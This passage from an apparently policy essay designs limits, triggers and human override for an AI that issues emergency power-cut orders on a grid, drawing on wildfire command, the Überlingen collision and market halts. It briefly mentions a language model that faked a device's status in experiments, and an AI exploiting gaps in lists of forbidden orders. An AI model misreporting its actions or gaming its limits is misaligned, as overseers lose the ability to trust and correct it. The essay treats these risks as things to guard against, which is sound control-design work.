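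Incident commanders also plan in fixed operational periods, each with an action plan that records the objectives, tactics and assignments. The grid operator could do the same at each change of shift. The responsible officer would decide which customers to spare and how much reserve to keep, and the AI would then choose among the remaining customers. This would let people correct the AI at regular intervals without judging every order.

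An outgoing commander briefs the successor, and everyone working on the incident learns of the change. A new responsible officer would need to know the total cut so far, the directives in force, any refusals and any faulty data. If engineers replace the AI's software during the emergency, they also change the decision-maker, even though the orders look the same. The operator should forbid such updates or treat them as a transfer of command.

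As a model for the AI's authority, the incident command system lacks protections that a factory needs when it receives a directive. The factory has never joined the operator's organization, whereas an incident commander directs people and equipment that agencies have assigned to the incident. Those people are trained for the work and know whom they report to.

### A delegation letter, clause by clause

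US agencies rank incidents from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1. In the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Commanders Type 3, 4, and 5* (2025), the supervisors of two national forests in New Mexico delegate authority over the three simplest types. The table lists the main clauses of their letter and suggests an equivalent of each for the grid operator's AI.

| Clause for a human commander | Equivalent for the AI |
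|---|---|
| Commanders may take charge of incidents that match their qualifications, which must be current | The instrument names one tested software version, and any update suspends the authority until staff have retested it |
| The letter stays in force until the supervisors rescind or replace it | The authority ends after 72 hours without anyone having to act |
| The authority covers every district of both forests | The authority covers the 60 customers on a list |
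| Commanders must tell the dispatch centre and everyone on scene who is in command | Every directive carries the responsible officer's name and telephone number |
| Commanders explain their intent often | The officer writes the objective, and each directive states the reason for the cut |
| When there is no time for complete analysis, commanders use their experience and judgement | In conditions outside those tested, the AI issues no new directives and alerts the officer |
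| Commanders avoid tactics that simply transfer risk from one resource to another | The AI may not relieve one power line by overloading another |
| Commanders order enough staff to keep an adequate span of control | The AI may not create sub-agents that the instrument does not list |
| Commanders take on no other duties | The AI does no other work during the emergency, such as buying power |
| Commanders print their name and sign | The responsible officer signs |

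The clause on judgement is the hardest to adapt. The supervisors can rely on a commander's judgement because the commander has trained for years and has, in their words, "demonstrated a fitness for command". The same clause would give an AI open-ended discretion in conditions where nobody has tested it.

A letter from the North Idaho Zone (2025) offers a better model. It acknowledges that some fires will exceed a commander's training or resources, but says the commander can still create and hold an "anchor point", a secure place from which to fight the fire, until conditions improve or help arrives. The AI's equivalent is to leave existing cuts in place, issue no new ones and call the officer. The shortage may grow while the AI waits, and the automatic relays may then disconnect customers regardless of who can bear losing power. The operator should rehearse that outcome before relying on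 this rule.

These letters often grant authority for an open-ended period, which an AI should not have. The U.S. Wildland Fire Service's *Appendix A—USWFS Authorities/Actions* (2026) requires every assignment of authority to have an end date or an end condition, but it accepts "until superseded or revoked" as a condition. A human commander notices when a fire is out and goes home, but software may keep its permissions for months because nobody remembered to remove them.

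The US National Interagency Fire Center's template *Delegation of Authority* ends with the line "I accept this delegation" and a space for the commander to sign. Software cannot accept a duty, so the responsible officer has to accept it. The officer should also be free to decline, for instance if the operator has provided no training on the AI or expects the officer to run another desk at the same time.

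Other letters set reporting duties. Teton Interagency Fire's *2026 Incident Commander Delegation of Authority for Initial Attack* (2026) requires an update every morning and afternoon, and immediate notice of injuries and significant changes. The Central Utah Fire Management Board's *Delegation of Authority and Letter of Expectations* (2025) also requires a summary of actions within five days of the end of an incident. If an AI reported every order as it issued it, the messages might overwhelm the officer. The operator should keep a complete log for later and alert the officer only to events that may need a decision, such as a refusal or a customer whose meter shows no change.

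### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. The account below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

TCAS queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. At that height, it issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look out, about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. The system is designed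 for pilots to respond within five seconds.

A single controller in Zurich was handling both jets. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The controller was moving between two workstations to guide a third aircraft. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call him.

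| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot is starting to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the pilot responds within about two seconds |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | The aircraft is descending |
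| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. If only one of the jets had descended, there would have been roughly 1,100 feet between them. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller, the other obeyed TCAS, and both were told to descend. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

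BFU blamed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory, but it also blamed the rules. The international procedures left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict, while another international document warned them against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but it also described the controller's instructions, along with keeping a lookout, as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

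In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

TCAS has this priority only within narrow limits. It can instruct a crew to change height but not to turn. The Tupolev's TCAS gave no instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft was below 900 feet in a descent or below 1,100 feet in a climb. A warning from the separate ground-proximity system took precedence over TCAS. Once the danger is past, TCAS announces "clear of conflict", and the crew returns to the controller's last clearance.

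### Whose order should prevail

Aviation had good reasons to give the machine's instructions priority over the controller's, and some of them apply to the grid. The two TCAS units coordinate their instructions, so a controller who reverses one undermines the other. An AI's 24 orders also depend on one another. If a controller telephones a factory and exempts it from a 25 MW cut, the AI will detect the shortfall and may cut another customer. If the controller and the AI each order a cut to fill the same 25 MW gap, two factories lose power when cutting one would have been enough.

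TCAS also had fresher information than the controller, because it recalculated every second while the radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds. The grid operator's AI may have a similar advantage, but stale or faulty meter data could remove it.

The remaining reasons do not apply to the AI. TCAS applies a published logic to a single physical problem, and engineers can replay an encounter to check whether it worked as designed, but the AI exercises discretion. A resolution advisory also leaves pilots about half a minute, whereas a shortage in the example lasts ten minutes, long enough for a person to notice and stop a serious mistake. The responsible officer's decision should therefore prevail over the AI's.

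The officer should exercise that power through the same system that carries the AI's orders. Each customer would then have only one directive in force at a time, and the AI would be notified at once that it had to find 25 MW elsewhere. A human override is dangerous if the person using it cannot see what the machine has already ordered. The Zurich controller never knew that TCAS had told the Boeing's crew to descend, because the equipment that could have sent advisories to the ground automatically was not in use and the crew's radio report came 23 seconds after the advisory.

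Only the responsible officer or a named deputy should have the power to countermand the AI. If any of a dozen controllers could do so by telephone, customers would face conflicting orders, as the Tupolev crew did. A controller who thinks an order is wrong should call the officer.

Physical protection should rank above both the officer and the AI, just as an aircraft's ground-proximity warning ranks above its collision-avoidance system (TCAS). If a relay disconnects a factory because grid frequency is falling, neither the AI nor the officer may order the factory to reconnect until the grid is stable.

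The AI also has to check whether the recipients of its orders carry them out. Eurocontrol tested a TCAS modification that engineers had developed before the accident. It would have reversed the first advisories when the Tupolev kept descending, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had obeyed the new advisory. The grid operator's AI should likewise count a cut only when the customer's meter shows it.

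### When an addressee may refuse

North American grid companies already work under a rule that limits when they can refuse orders. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Under two of them, TOP-001 and IRO-001, companies such as power station operators and local distributors must comply with an operating instruction unless they physically cannot carry it out or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. They cannot refuse because of cost or because they believe the instruction is unwise. A company that cannot comply must inform whoever gave the instruction.

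These standards would not settle the example, because they bind companies that form part of the power system, and an ordinary factory is not usually one of them. NERC also defines an operating instruction as a command by "operating personnel", which suggests that an order from an AI acting alone does not count as one.

Wildfire agencies give individuals a similar right. In the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Commander Delegation of Authority Calendar Year 2026* (2026), two forest supervisors in Michigan confirm that all personnel may refuse an unsafe assignment by following a turn-down protocol. The protocol, which is in the pocket guide that firefighters carry, requires a supervisor who offers the assignment to another crew to tell that crew that someone has refused it and why. An AI should do the same. If a glassworks refuses a cut because its furnace would crack, the AI should check for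 that danger before it sends the order to another glassworks.

Customers of the grid operator should be able to refuse an order on the NERC grounds or because it is plainly outside the AI's authority. For example, they could refuse an order to cut more than half of a customer's load, or one that arrives after the 72 hours have ended. Customers can check these limits in seconds, so their right to refuse is a useful safeguard if the AI's own controls fail.

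A refusal should take effect at once, and the AI should have no power to overrule it. The customer knows its own plant, and a wrong order to a chemical works could kill people. The customer should still have to give its reason, carry out whatever part of the order it safely can, and keep records that an inspector can check. After the emergency, the operator could seek a penalty for a false refusal.

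Customers might refuse whenever an order is expensive. Suppose six of the 24 customers refuse cuts of 25 MW each. The AI is then 150 MW short and must issue six more orders, which takes two and a half minutes at its usual pace. The other 36 customers could supply up to 900 MW, so the AI can recover if it learns of the refusals early. The refused cuts must also stop counting towards the 600 MW ceiling, or the AI will have no room to replace them. Widespread refusal would still defeat the scheme, and compensating customers for lost production would do more to prevent it than narrowing the grounds for refusal.

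### Several AI systems under one grant

An operator may divide the work among sub-agents, separate AI processes that each handle part of the task. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) ask what the chain of command is when AI agents conflict. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person, with software that checks the legal terms as the agent acts. Their design has not yet been validated empirically, but a small operator can apply the basic idea by listing its sub-agents alongside one officer's name.

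Limits can fail when several agents share them. Suppose each of three sub-agents handles 20 customers that together draw 1,000 MW. If each sub-agent treats the 600 MW ceiling as its own, each can cut its customers by half, or 500 MW. Together they could cut 1,500 MW, two and a half times what the grant allows, even though each stays under 600 MW.

The operator could give each sub-agent a fixed share of 200 MW. This is safe even if the sub-agents lose contact with one another, but one district may run out of suitable customers while another has capacity to spare. A shared register, in which each sub-agent reserves part of the 600 MW before it issues an order, is more flexible. If the register fails, however, the sub-agents cannot check how much is left. The better arrangement is for the sub-agents to use the register and stop issuing orders if it fails.

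The U.S. Wildland Fire Service's rules for delegating authority offer a sound model for the rest. An official who delegates a power must do so in a signed document, and may later revoke the delegation or require approval for the power's use. Officials may not delegate certain powers. Normally only one person at a time may exercise a given authority. An agency with several fires can appoint an acting chief for one of them and hand over only the wildfire powers. For the AI, this would mean that each customer belongs to one sub-agent, and no sub-agent can create another or give away its share.

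Two organizations may also run separate AI systems, each with its own emergency authority. A grid operator's AI might order a pumping station to cut its load while a flood agency's AI orders it to pump at full power. Under FEMA's unified command, human agencies direct an incident jointly while each keeps its own legal authority, but this depends on people meeting and agreeing. For AI systems, the two organizations should agree in advance on which uses of power take priority, such as flood pumps before factories, and give the pumping station one phone number to call if it still receives conflicting orders.

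### A model priority clause

The following clause applies these rules to the invented grid operator. Its two-minute limit for refusals is a starting point to test in exercises.

1. **Protection and safety.** No directive overrides an automatic protective device or a legal duty to keep people safe.
2. **One directive at a time.** The AI and the responsible officer shall issue all directives through a single register. Each directive shall carry a number, the officer's name and an end time no more than 4 hours after its start. A new directive to a customer replaces the previous one.
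3. **The officer prevails.** The responsible officer, or the named deputy if the officer is unavailable, may cancel or replace any directive without giving a reason. The AI may not reissue a cancelled directive, or one with the same effect, without that person's consent.
4. **Other staff.** An instruction from any other employee does not change a directive. An employee who believes that a directive is wrong shall inform the officer immediately.
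5. **Refusal.** A customer may refuse all or part of a directive that it physically cannot carry out, that would endanger people, damage equipment or break the law, or that plainly exceeds the AI's authority. The customer shall give its reason within two minutes and carry out any part that it safely can. The AI may not overrule a refusal.
6. **Sub-agents.** Only sub-agents listed in this instrument may issue directives. Each customer shall belong to one sub-agent. The cuts ordered by all sub-agents together may not exceed 600 MW, and no sub-agent may create another or transfer its authority.
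7. **Loss of contact.** If the register fails, or the AI can reach neither the officer nor the deputy, the AI shall issue no new directives. Existing directives stand until they end, unless the officer or deputy cancels them by telephone using a code agreed with the customer in advance.

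## Defining what starts the emergency and who declares it

The AI's authority depends on a declared emergency, so whoever controls the declaration also controls the authority. An expiry date gives little protection if someone can declare a new emergency at will. The delegation instrument therefore has to define the trigger precisely and name the person or measurement that determines whether it has occurred.

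### Whether the user of a power may declare the emergency

Under an old rule, the person who uses an emergency power should not be the one who declares the emergency. In the Roman Republic, a consul named the dictator, usually at the Senate's request, and by custom did not name himself.

The main argument for the rule is that a declaration gives more power to whoever uses it, so they have a reason to find an emergency in doubtful cases. In 1952, a US Supreme Court justice warned that unchecked emergency powers would "kindle emergencies". Raw Story's *Supreme Court justice's dire 1952 warning has come true* reports that Ben Diamond, a legal scholar, believes President Trump's second term has proved the warning right.

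Under US law, the president both declares a national emergency and uses the powers that the declaration makes available. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* compares the president's nearly 150 emergency powers to tools in a vault, which a declaration under the National Emergencies Act unlocks for a limited time.

*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes how President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said of the declaration, "I didn't need to do this." In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many US emergency powers have become near-blank checks.

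The arguments against separating the two roles are that it takes time and that the person handling a crisis often knows most about it. Separation can also be a formality, because a declarer who relies on information from whoever will use the powers will tend to agree with them. Some laws therefore let one person declare the emergency and use the powers, subject to a later check, as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act does. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* supports a similar reform in the United States, the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which a declaration would need Congress's approval to continue after 30 days.

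Courts can provide another check. Scholars writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation defend a test that judges could use to evaluate emergency measures, but only in stable democracies with active courts, strong checks and clear sunset clauses. In *Clarity Before Crisis*, an essay on financial regulation, Menon (2026) considers judicial review valuable but no substitute for a well-designed statute. This point applies even more to the hypothetical grid's short-lived orders.

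Separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to act in it has fewer drawbacks for an AI than for a president, because officials can write the trigger months ahead and the AI can share what it knows as advice. The AI should therefore never declare the emergency that gives it authority. Nor should the trigger depend on the AI's own forecast, since the AI would then be declaring the emergency indirectly.

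The grid operator also has an interest in declaring a shortage if cuts cost it less than buying expensive power. The energy regulator should therefore set the threshold, even if the operator's staff apply it.

### Three ways to start the authority

| Design | How the authority starts in the grid example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Human declaration | The responsible officer judges that supply is about to fall short and declares an emergency | The officer declares too readily, or too late |
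| Measured threshold | The authority starts when the measured shortage passes a set level | A faulty reading starts it, or a real emergency does not fit the formula |
| Threshold with human confirmation | The shortage passes the set level and the officer confirms that it is real | The officer confirms out of habit, or is not at the desk |

Under the third design, neither an ambitious officer nor a broken meter can activate the authority alone. This design adds some delay, and it will not activate the authority in an emergency that the formula's writers did not foresee, such as the Iberian blackout, which was caused by high voltage rather than a shortage. People should handle those cases under their ordinary powers.

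### Germany's federal emergency brake

In April 2021, Germany's parliament passed a law that automatically switched Covid restrictions on and off based on the number of new infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, published this number daily.

If a city or district was above 100 on three consecutive days, the restrictions began there on the second day afterwards, without any official having to issue an order. A district that was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday therefore had a curfew from Friday. It ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., with exceptions such as work and medical emergencies. A household could meet only one person from outside it, plus that person's children under 14.

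The restrictions ended two days after the rate had been below 100 on five consecutive working days. Lifting them took longer than imposing them, so a district with a rate close to 100 would not move in and out of curfew every few days. The law took effect on 23 April and the restrictions could last until 30 June, but they applied nowhere after 11 June.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)*, an order of 19 November 2021, rejected complaints against the curfew and the limits on meetings. The court accepted the infection rate as a trigger because it gave the earliest warning of rising infections, gave an early sign of the burden on hospitals, and was easy for the public to find and understand. The court held that parliament was free to choose 100 as the threshold, and that people could foresee when the restrictions would apply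 because local authorities had to announce the start and end dates.

The judges acknowledged that when a law applies without any official's decision, it leaves less room for individual circumstances. Such a law also weighed more heavily on people, who could not avoid the restrictions by taking their own precautions. But the rules were general, officials still interpreted and enforced them, and anyone could ask an administrative court whether a restriction applied to them. The short duration and the regional differences reduced the burden. The judges added that the longer a measure lasts, the less a legislature may rely on its first, uncertain forecast if it could obtain better evidence.

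The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, objects that the court gave parliament wide latitude and asked only whether parliament's judgement was justifiable. The ruling is therefore good evidence that German law allows a formula to start emergency restrictions, but weak evidence that 100 was the right figure.

The court's reasoning also supports an automatic trigger far more than it supports an AI's discretion afterwards, and a grid operator would need support for both. The German formula activated rules that parliament had already written, whereas the grid's trigger would let an AI choose whose power to cut. A factory could foresee when it might receive an order, but not whether it would receive one or how large the cut would be.

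### Trading halts on US stock markets

US exchanges use a much faster formula, which they introduced in 2013 after share prices suddenly crashed in 2010. It keeps the price of each share within a band around a reference price. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how the formula worked at the time.

The reference price starts as the day's opening price. It then moves to the average price of the last five minutes whenever that average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. The band was 5 per cent either side of the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most other shares. Both bands were twice as wide before 9:45 a.m. and after 3:35 p.m.

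If a large company's reference price is $100, nobody can trade its shares below $95 or above $105. Trading pauses for at least five minutes if the lowest price any seller is asking stays at $95, or the highest bid stays at $105, for more than 15 seconds. The US market regulator's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (SEC, 2019) cites analyses in which over 90 per cent of episodes at these limits ended within five seconds. The 15-second wait therefore prevents many unnecessary pauses with little downside.

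#### The halts of 24 August 2015

On the morning of Monday, August 24, the market opened about 5 per cent down and fell for a few more minutes before recovering. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the formula produced 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. An earlier sample in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) averaged about 29 halts a day.

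Many of the halts did not stop a fall. Dan Gray of the SEC's staff reported in the agency's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) that more than half were repeats in the same securities, and more than half came while the market was recovering. SIFMA's *Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), a letter from a financial trade association, adds that over 60 per cent followed a price rise. Of those, 88 per cent came shortly after 9:45, when the bands narrowed to half their width, so a price that was acceptable at 9:44 could set off a halt a minute later without having moved.

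The way trading resumed also caused repeat halts. The main exchange for these funds limited the price at which its reopening auctions could settle, so many orders remained unfilled. Gray thought those orders very likely went straight into the ordinary market, which could not absorb them well.

A second formula failed to trigger on the same morning. A market-wide breaker pauses all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of the regulator's research note, gives the published index's largest fall as 5.2 per cent, although the biggest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8 per cent. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, which probably hid part of the fall. Stale data can therefore prevent a real start, in addition to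 the false starts that faulty data can cause.

#### What regulators changed

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| When a share opened without a trade, its reference price was often distorted | From July 2016, exchanges used the previous closing price in such cases |
| Trading resumed at poor prices and halted again | From November 2017, trading could resume only after an auction on the listing exchange, with a price range that widens in steps |
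| The bands narrowed abruptly at 9:45 | In April 2019, the SEC approved an end to the double width at the opening |
| The scheme was still a pilot | The same decision made it permanent, with quarterly and annual reports and special reports on request after major events |

The exchanges' analysis of past trading suggested that the third change, narrower bands at the opening, could quadruple the number of times that shares reached the bands, although the exchanges expected traders to adapt. The SEC accepted this risk. Bands that are too wide let people trade at prices far from a share's value, while bands that are too narrow cause frequent pauses that stop the market from finding the right price. The regulator setting a threshold for an AI's authority faces the same choice between missed emergencies and false ones, and should make that choice openly.

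The grid operator can also avoid two of the scheme's mistakes. The operator's threshold should not change abruptly at a set time of day, and its trigger should respond only to a shortage, not to every large movement in supply or demand.

The stock market also provides some evidence about human declarations. Regulators use the term "straddle state" for when only the buying price or only the selling price is outside the band. Nobody can then trade at that price, but trading pauses only if the listing exchange declares a pause. In less than four months of 2014, more than 4,000 straddle states lasted longer than half an hour. According to the SEC, no exchange had declared a pause in a straddle state by late 2016. Most of these securities are rarely traded, so the exchanges may have seen no need. But a drafter should not assume that someone with the power to declare an emergency will use it.

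### A false earthquake alert in December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to a Reuters report in Aletihad, people in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts to drop, cover and hold on. The agency quickly cancelled the warning. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the system's first "through and through" false alert.

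USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five measuring stations. Three sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they were not enough.

When stations agree, an operator should count independent sources rather than instruments, because one shared fault can make several stations wrong at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five stations has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at a given moment. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong together is 0.001⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. If three of them depend on the same communications link, and that link has the same 0.1 per cent chance of failing, three separate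 faults are enough to make all five wrong. The chance is then 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is a million times greater.

A false earthquake alert is only advice, and most people who took cover lost a minute or two, whereas a factory that obeys a false order could lose hours of production. The grid operator also has ten minutes to check. An earthquake warning is useful only within seconds, so USGS has to improve its safeguards without slowing the alerts.

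### How often the grid's trigger would be wrong

Suppose a program checks every five minutes whether the invented grid is about to run short of power, which makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 checks a year. Suppose also that 0.1 per cent of readings falsely show a shortage, and that the program detects all 12 real shortages in a year.

False starts: 105,120 × 0.001 ≈ 105

Share of starts that are real: 12 / (12 + 105) ≈ 10 per cent

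Real shortages are so rare that about nine in ten emergency starts are false, even though each reading has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm.

The 72-hour limit makes this worse if nothing ends the authority sooner. If the false starts came at random and each restarted the 72-hour clock, the AI would hold emergency authority for more than half the year. The operator therefore needs a condition for ending the authority as well as one for starting it, as Germany has. For instance, the authority could end once supply has been adequate for six checks in a row (half an hour).

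Requiring two consecutive readings that show a shortage would reduce false starts. If errors are independent, the probability of two false readings in a row is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That gives about one false start every nine or ten years.

But errors in meters and communications often persist. If the same 105 false readings came from faults that each lasted an hour, or 12 checks, there would be about nine faults a year. Each would cause a false start under either rule, because the second reading would be as wrong as the first.

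| Rule | Type of error | False starts a year | Share of starts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | Independent | 105 | 10% |
| Two readings in a row | Independent | 0.1 | 99% |
| One reading | Each fault lasts an hour | 9 | 57% |
| Two readings in a row | Each fault lasts an hour | 9 | 57% |

The second reading also takes five minutes, half the time available. The AI would then have to issue one of its 24 orders every 12.5 seconds, and the factories would have less time to carry them out.

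Comparing two different instruments at the same moment would be better. The comparison takes seconds, and the instruments' errors may be close to independent if they share no power supply, software or communications line. One instrument could measure the power flowing into the grid and the other the grid's frequency. But frequency may not fall until the shortage has begun, so the operator would have to test whether this combination gives enough warning.

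The responsible officer should then confirm the shortage. This is one decision instead of 24, and if it takes a minute, nine minutes remain for the orders. Confirmation works only if most alarms are real. With the single-reading rule and independent errors, the officer would receive 117 alarms a year, about one every three days, and might start to dismiss them without looking. With two independent instruments, there would be about 12. The officer should also check a source the program does not use, for example by calling a power station that has supposedly failed.

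If the officer does not respond, the AI system's emergency authority should not start. The grid would then depend on its automatic relays, and an operator that finds this unacceptable should put a second person on duty.

The 0.1 per cent error rate is invented. An operator can measure its own rate by running the trigger for a year without connecting it to the AI's authority and recording every false alarm and how long it lasts. Twelve real shortages in that year would be too few to show reliably how often the trigger misses one.

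### Who can tamper with the readings

A formula removes the temptation to declare a false emergency only if the people who would gain from a declaration cannot change the formula's inputs. The grid operator could make a shortage appear in the data by exaggerating expected demand or leaving out its own reserves. A power company could create a real shortage by shutting down a plant. In January 2001, during California's power shortage, traders at the energy company Enron arranged for a Nevada power plant to shut down. An outside attacker could send false meter readings, either to trigger the AI's emergency authority or to hide a shortage until it is too late to respond.

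Some inputs can also change without anyone falsifying them. Germany's infection rate counted only cases that tests detected, so a district that tested fewer people would tend to have a lower rate.

The AI needs watching too, since a language model in the smart-home experiments faked a plug's status. The AI should be able to read the trigger's instruments but not to write to them or change their settings. It also should not decide how much reserve power the operator keeps, because a poor decision would cause more emergencies and so give it more authority.

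Frequency is a useful input partly because it is hard to fake. It is nearly the same across a connected grid, so the regulator can measure it with its own device at an ordinary socket. The operator should publish the readings used to start each emergency so that customers and the regulator can check them afterwards. These audits make repeated tampering harder to hide, although they cannot recover production that a factory has already lost.

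### Declaring an emergency before it exists

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that growing fear of catastrophic risks from AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Frazier is writing about powers held by officials, not by an AI, but the same problem arises for any trigger that depends on a prediction.

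Some prediction is necessary, and British emergency law allows it. If the grid operator waited until the shortage had begun, the AI would have no time to prevent the damage. But almost any risk can justify emergency powers if the forecast is allowed to extend far enough ahead. AI makes this harder because it can produce many more forecasts, and some of them will be alarming by chance.

The time-budget test suggests that the trigger should cover only shortages too close for people to handle. In the grid example, a shortage the operator expects within ten minutes could start the authority. One it expects tomorrow could not, because the operator would have a day to buy power, start another plant or ask customers to use less. If those measures fail, the shortage will still meet the trigger when it is ten minutes away.

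This limit is harder to apply to a danger that gives no measurable warning, such as a new kind of cyberattack. Officials may then have to rely on judgement, and courts may have to decide what counts as an emergency, as in the dispute over US government orders to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan running. This is a reason to leave such declarations to people who must justify them publicly, and to give the AI no authority to issue orders based on a distant forecast.

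## Limiting what the orders may cover

Once an emergency has started, the limit on what the AI may order determines how much damage a wrong order can do. An AI that can order only four-hour power cuts may ruin a day's production, but it cannot close a road or seize a generator. A drafter needs several kinds of limit, because an AI can obey one and still do harm that another would have prevented.

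### Seven kinds of limit

The table lists one limit of each kind for the invented grid operator. The figures for area, speed and cumulative burden are new to the example.

| Kind of limit | Limit for the operator's AI | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Orders only to reduce the shortage that started the emergency | The operator uses cuts to put pressure on a customer over an unpaid bill |
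| Subject | Only temporary cuts in the power a customer draws from the grid | The AI orders a factory to run its diesel generators |
| People | Only the 60 customers on a list | An order goes to a hospital |
| Area | No more than 300 MW of cuts in any one of three districts | One district's lines carry so little power that their voltage rises too far |
| Size | No more than half of any customer's load, and 600 MW in total | A plant loses so much power that it has to shut down |
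| Speed of change | No more than 100 MW a minute, up or down | 600 MW of demand returns at once and causes a new shortage |
| Cumulative burden | No customer under orders for more than 8 hours in any 24 | The same factory loses half its power for three days |

A limit such as "half of a customer's load" needs careful wording, because it could mean half of what the customer drew before the emergency or half of what it draws now. Under the second reading, one order could take a factory from 50 MW to 25 MW, and a replacement order could take it to 12.5 MW. The instrument should therefore require every cut to be measured from the customer's average load in the hour before the emergency began.

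The speed limit has to apply when the cuts end as well as when they begin. If the AI sets all 24 orders to end at six o'clock, 600 MW of demand could return within seconds. A limit of 100 MW a minute would spread the return over at least six minutes. It would still allow the cuts to be made in ten minutes, since that requires an average of 60 MW a minute.

Without a limit on cumulative burden, the AI could give one customer 18 four-hour orders in a row, filling the whole 72 hours. An average customer on half power would go without 25 × 72 = 1,800 megawatt-hours (MWh). With the eight-hour limit, it could lose at most 25 × 24 = 600 MWh.

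This protection also reduces what the AI can do in a long shortage. Cutting 600 MW for a full day takes 24 average customers at a time, or 24 × 24 = 576 customer-hours. With 60 customers, the eight-hour limit allows only 60 × 8 = 480 customer-hours, enough to maintain the full cut for 20 hours. The operator would have to find another source of power for the remaining four hours or accept a higher limit.

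### Permitted orders and forbidden orders

A drafter can list the only orders the AI may give, or allow any order except those on a prohibited list. British emergency law relies mainly on prohibitions. Section 23 of the Civil Contingencies Act, for example, bars emergency regulations from imposing conscription or outlawing strikes. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is closer to a permitted list, since it can tell a crew to change height but not to turn.

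| Situation | With a list of permitted orders | With a list of forbidden orders |
|---|---|---|
| An order nobody thought of would help | The AI cannot issue it | The AI can issue it |
| An order nobody thought of would do harm | The AI cannot issue it | The AI can issue it |
| The wording is vague | The AI may read its powers too broadly | The AI may read the prohibitions too narrowly |
| Two harmless orders do harm together | The AI can issue both | The AI can issue both |

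A list of permitted orders fails when an emergency calls for something its writers left out. For example, a list that permitted only power cuts would have been unlikely to help in the Iberian blackout. A list of forbidden orders fails when its writers overlook a way of doing harm. If the list forbids cutting power to hospitals, the AI may still cut power to the pumping station that supplies a hospital's water. An AI is more likely than an official to find such gaps because it can compare far more combinations of cuts when looking for the best one.

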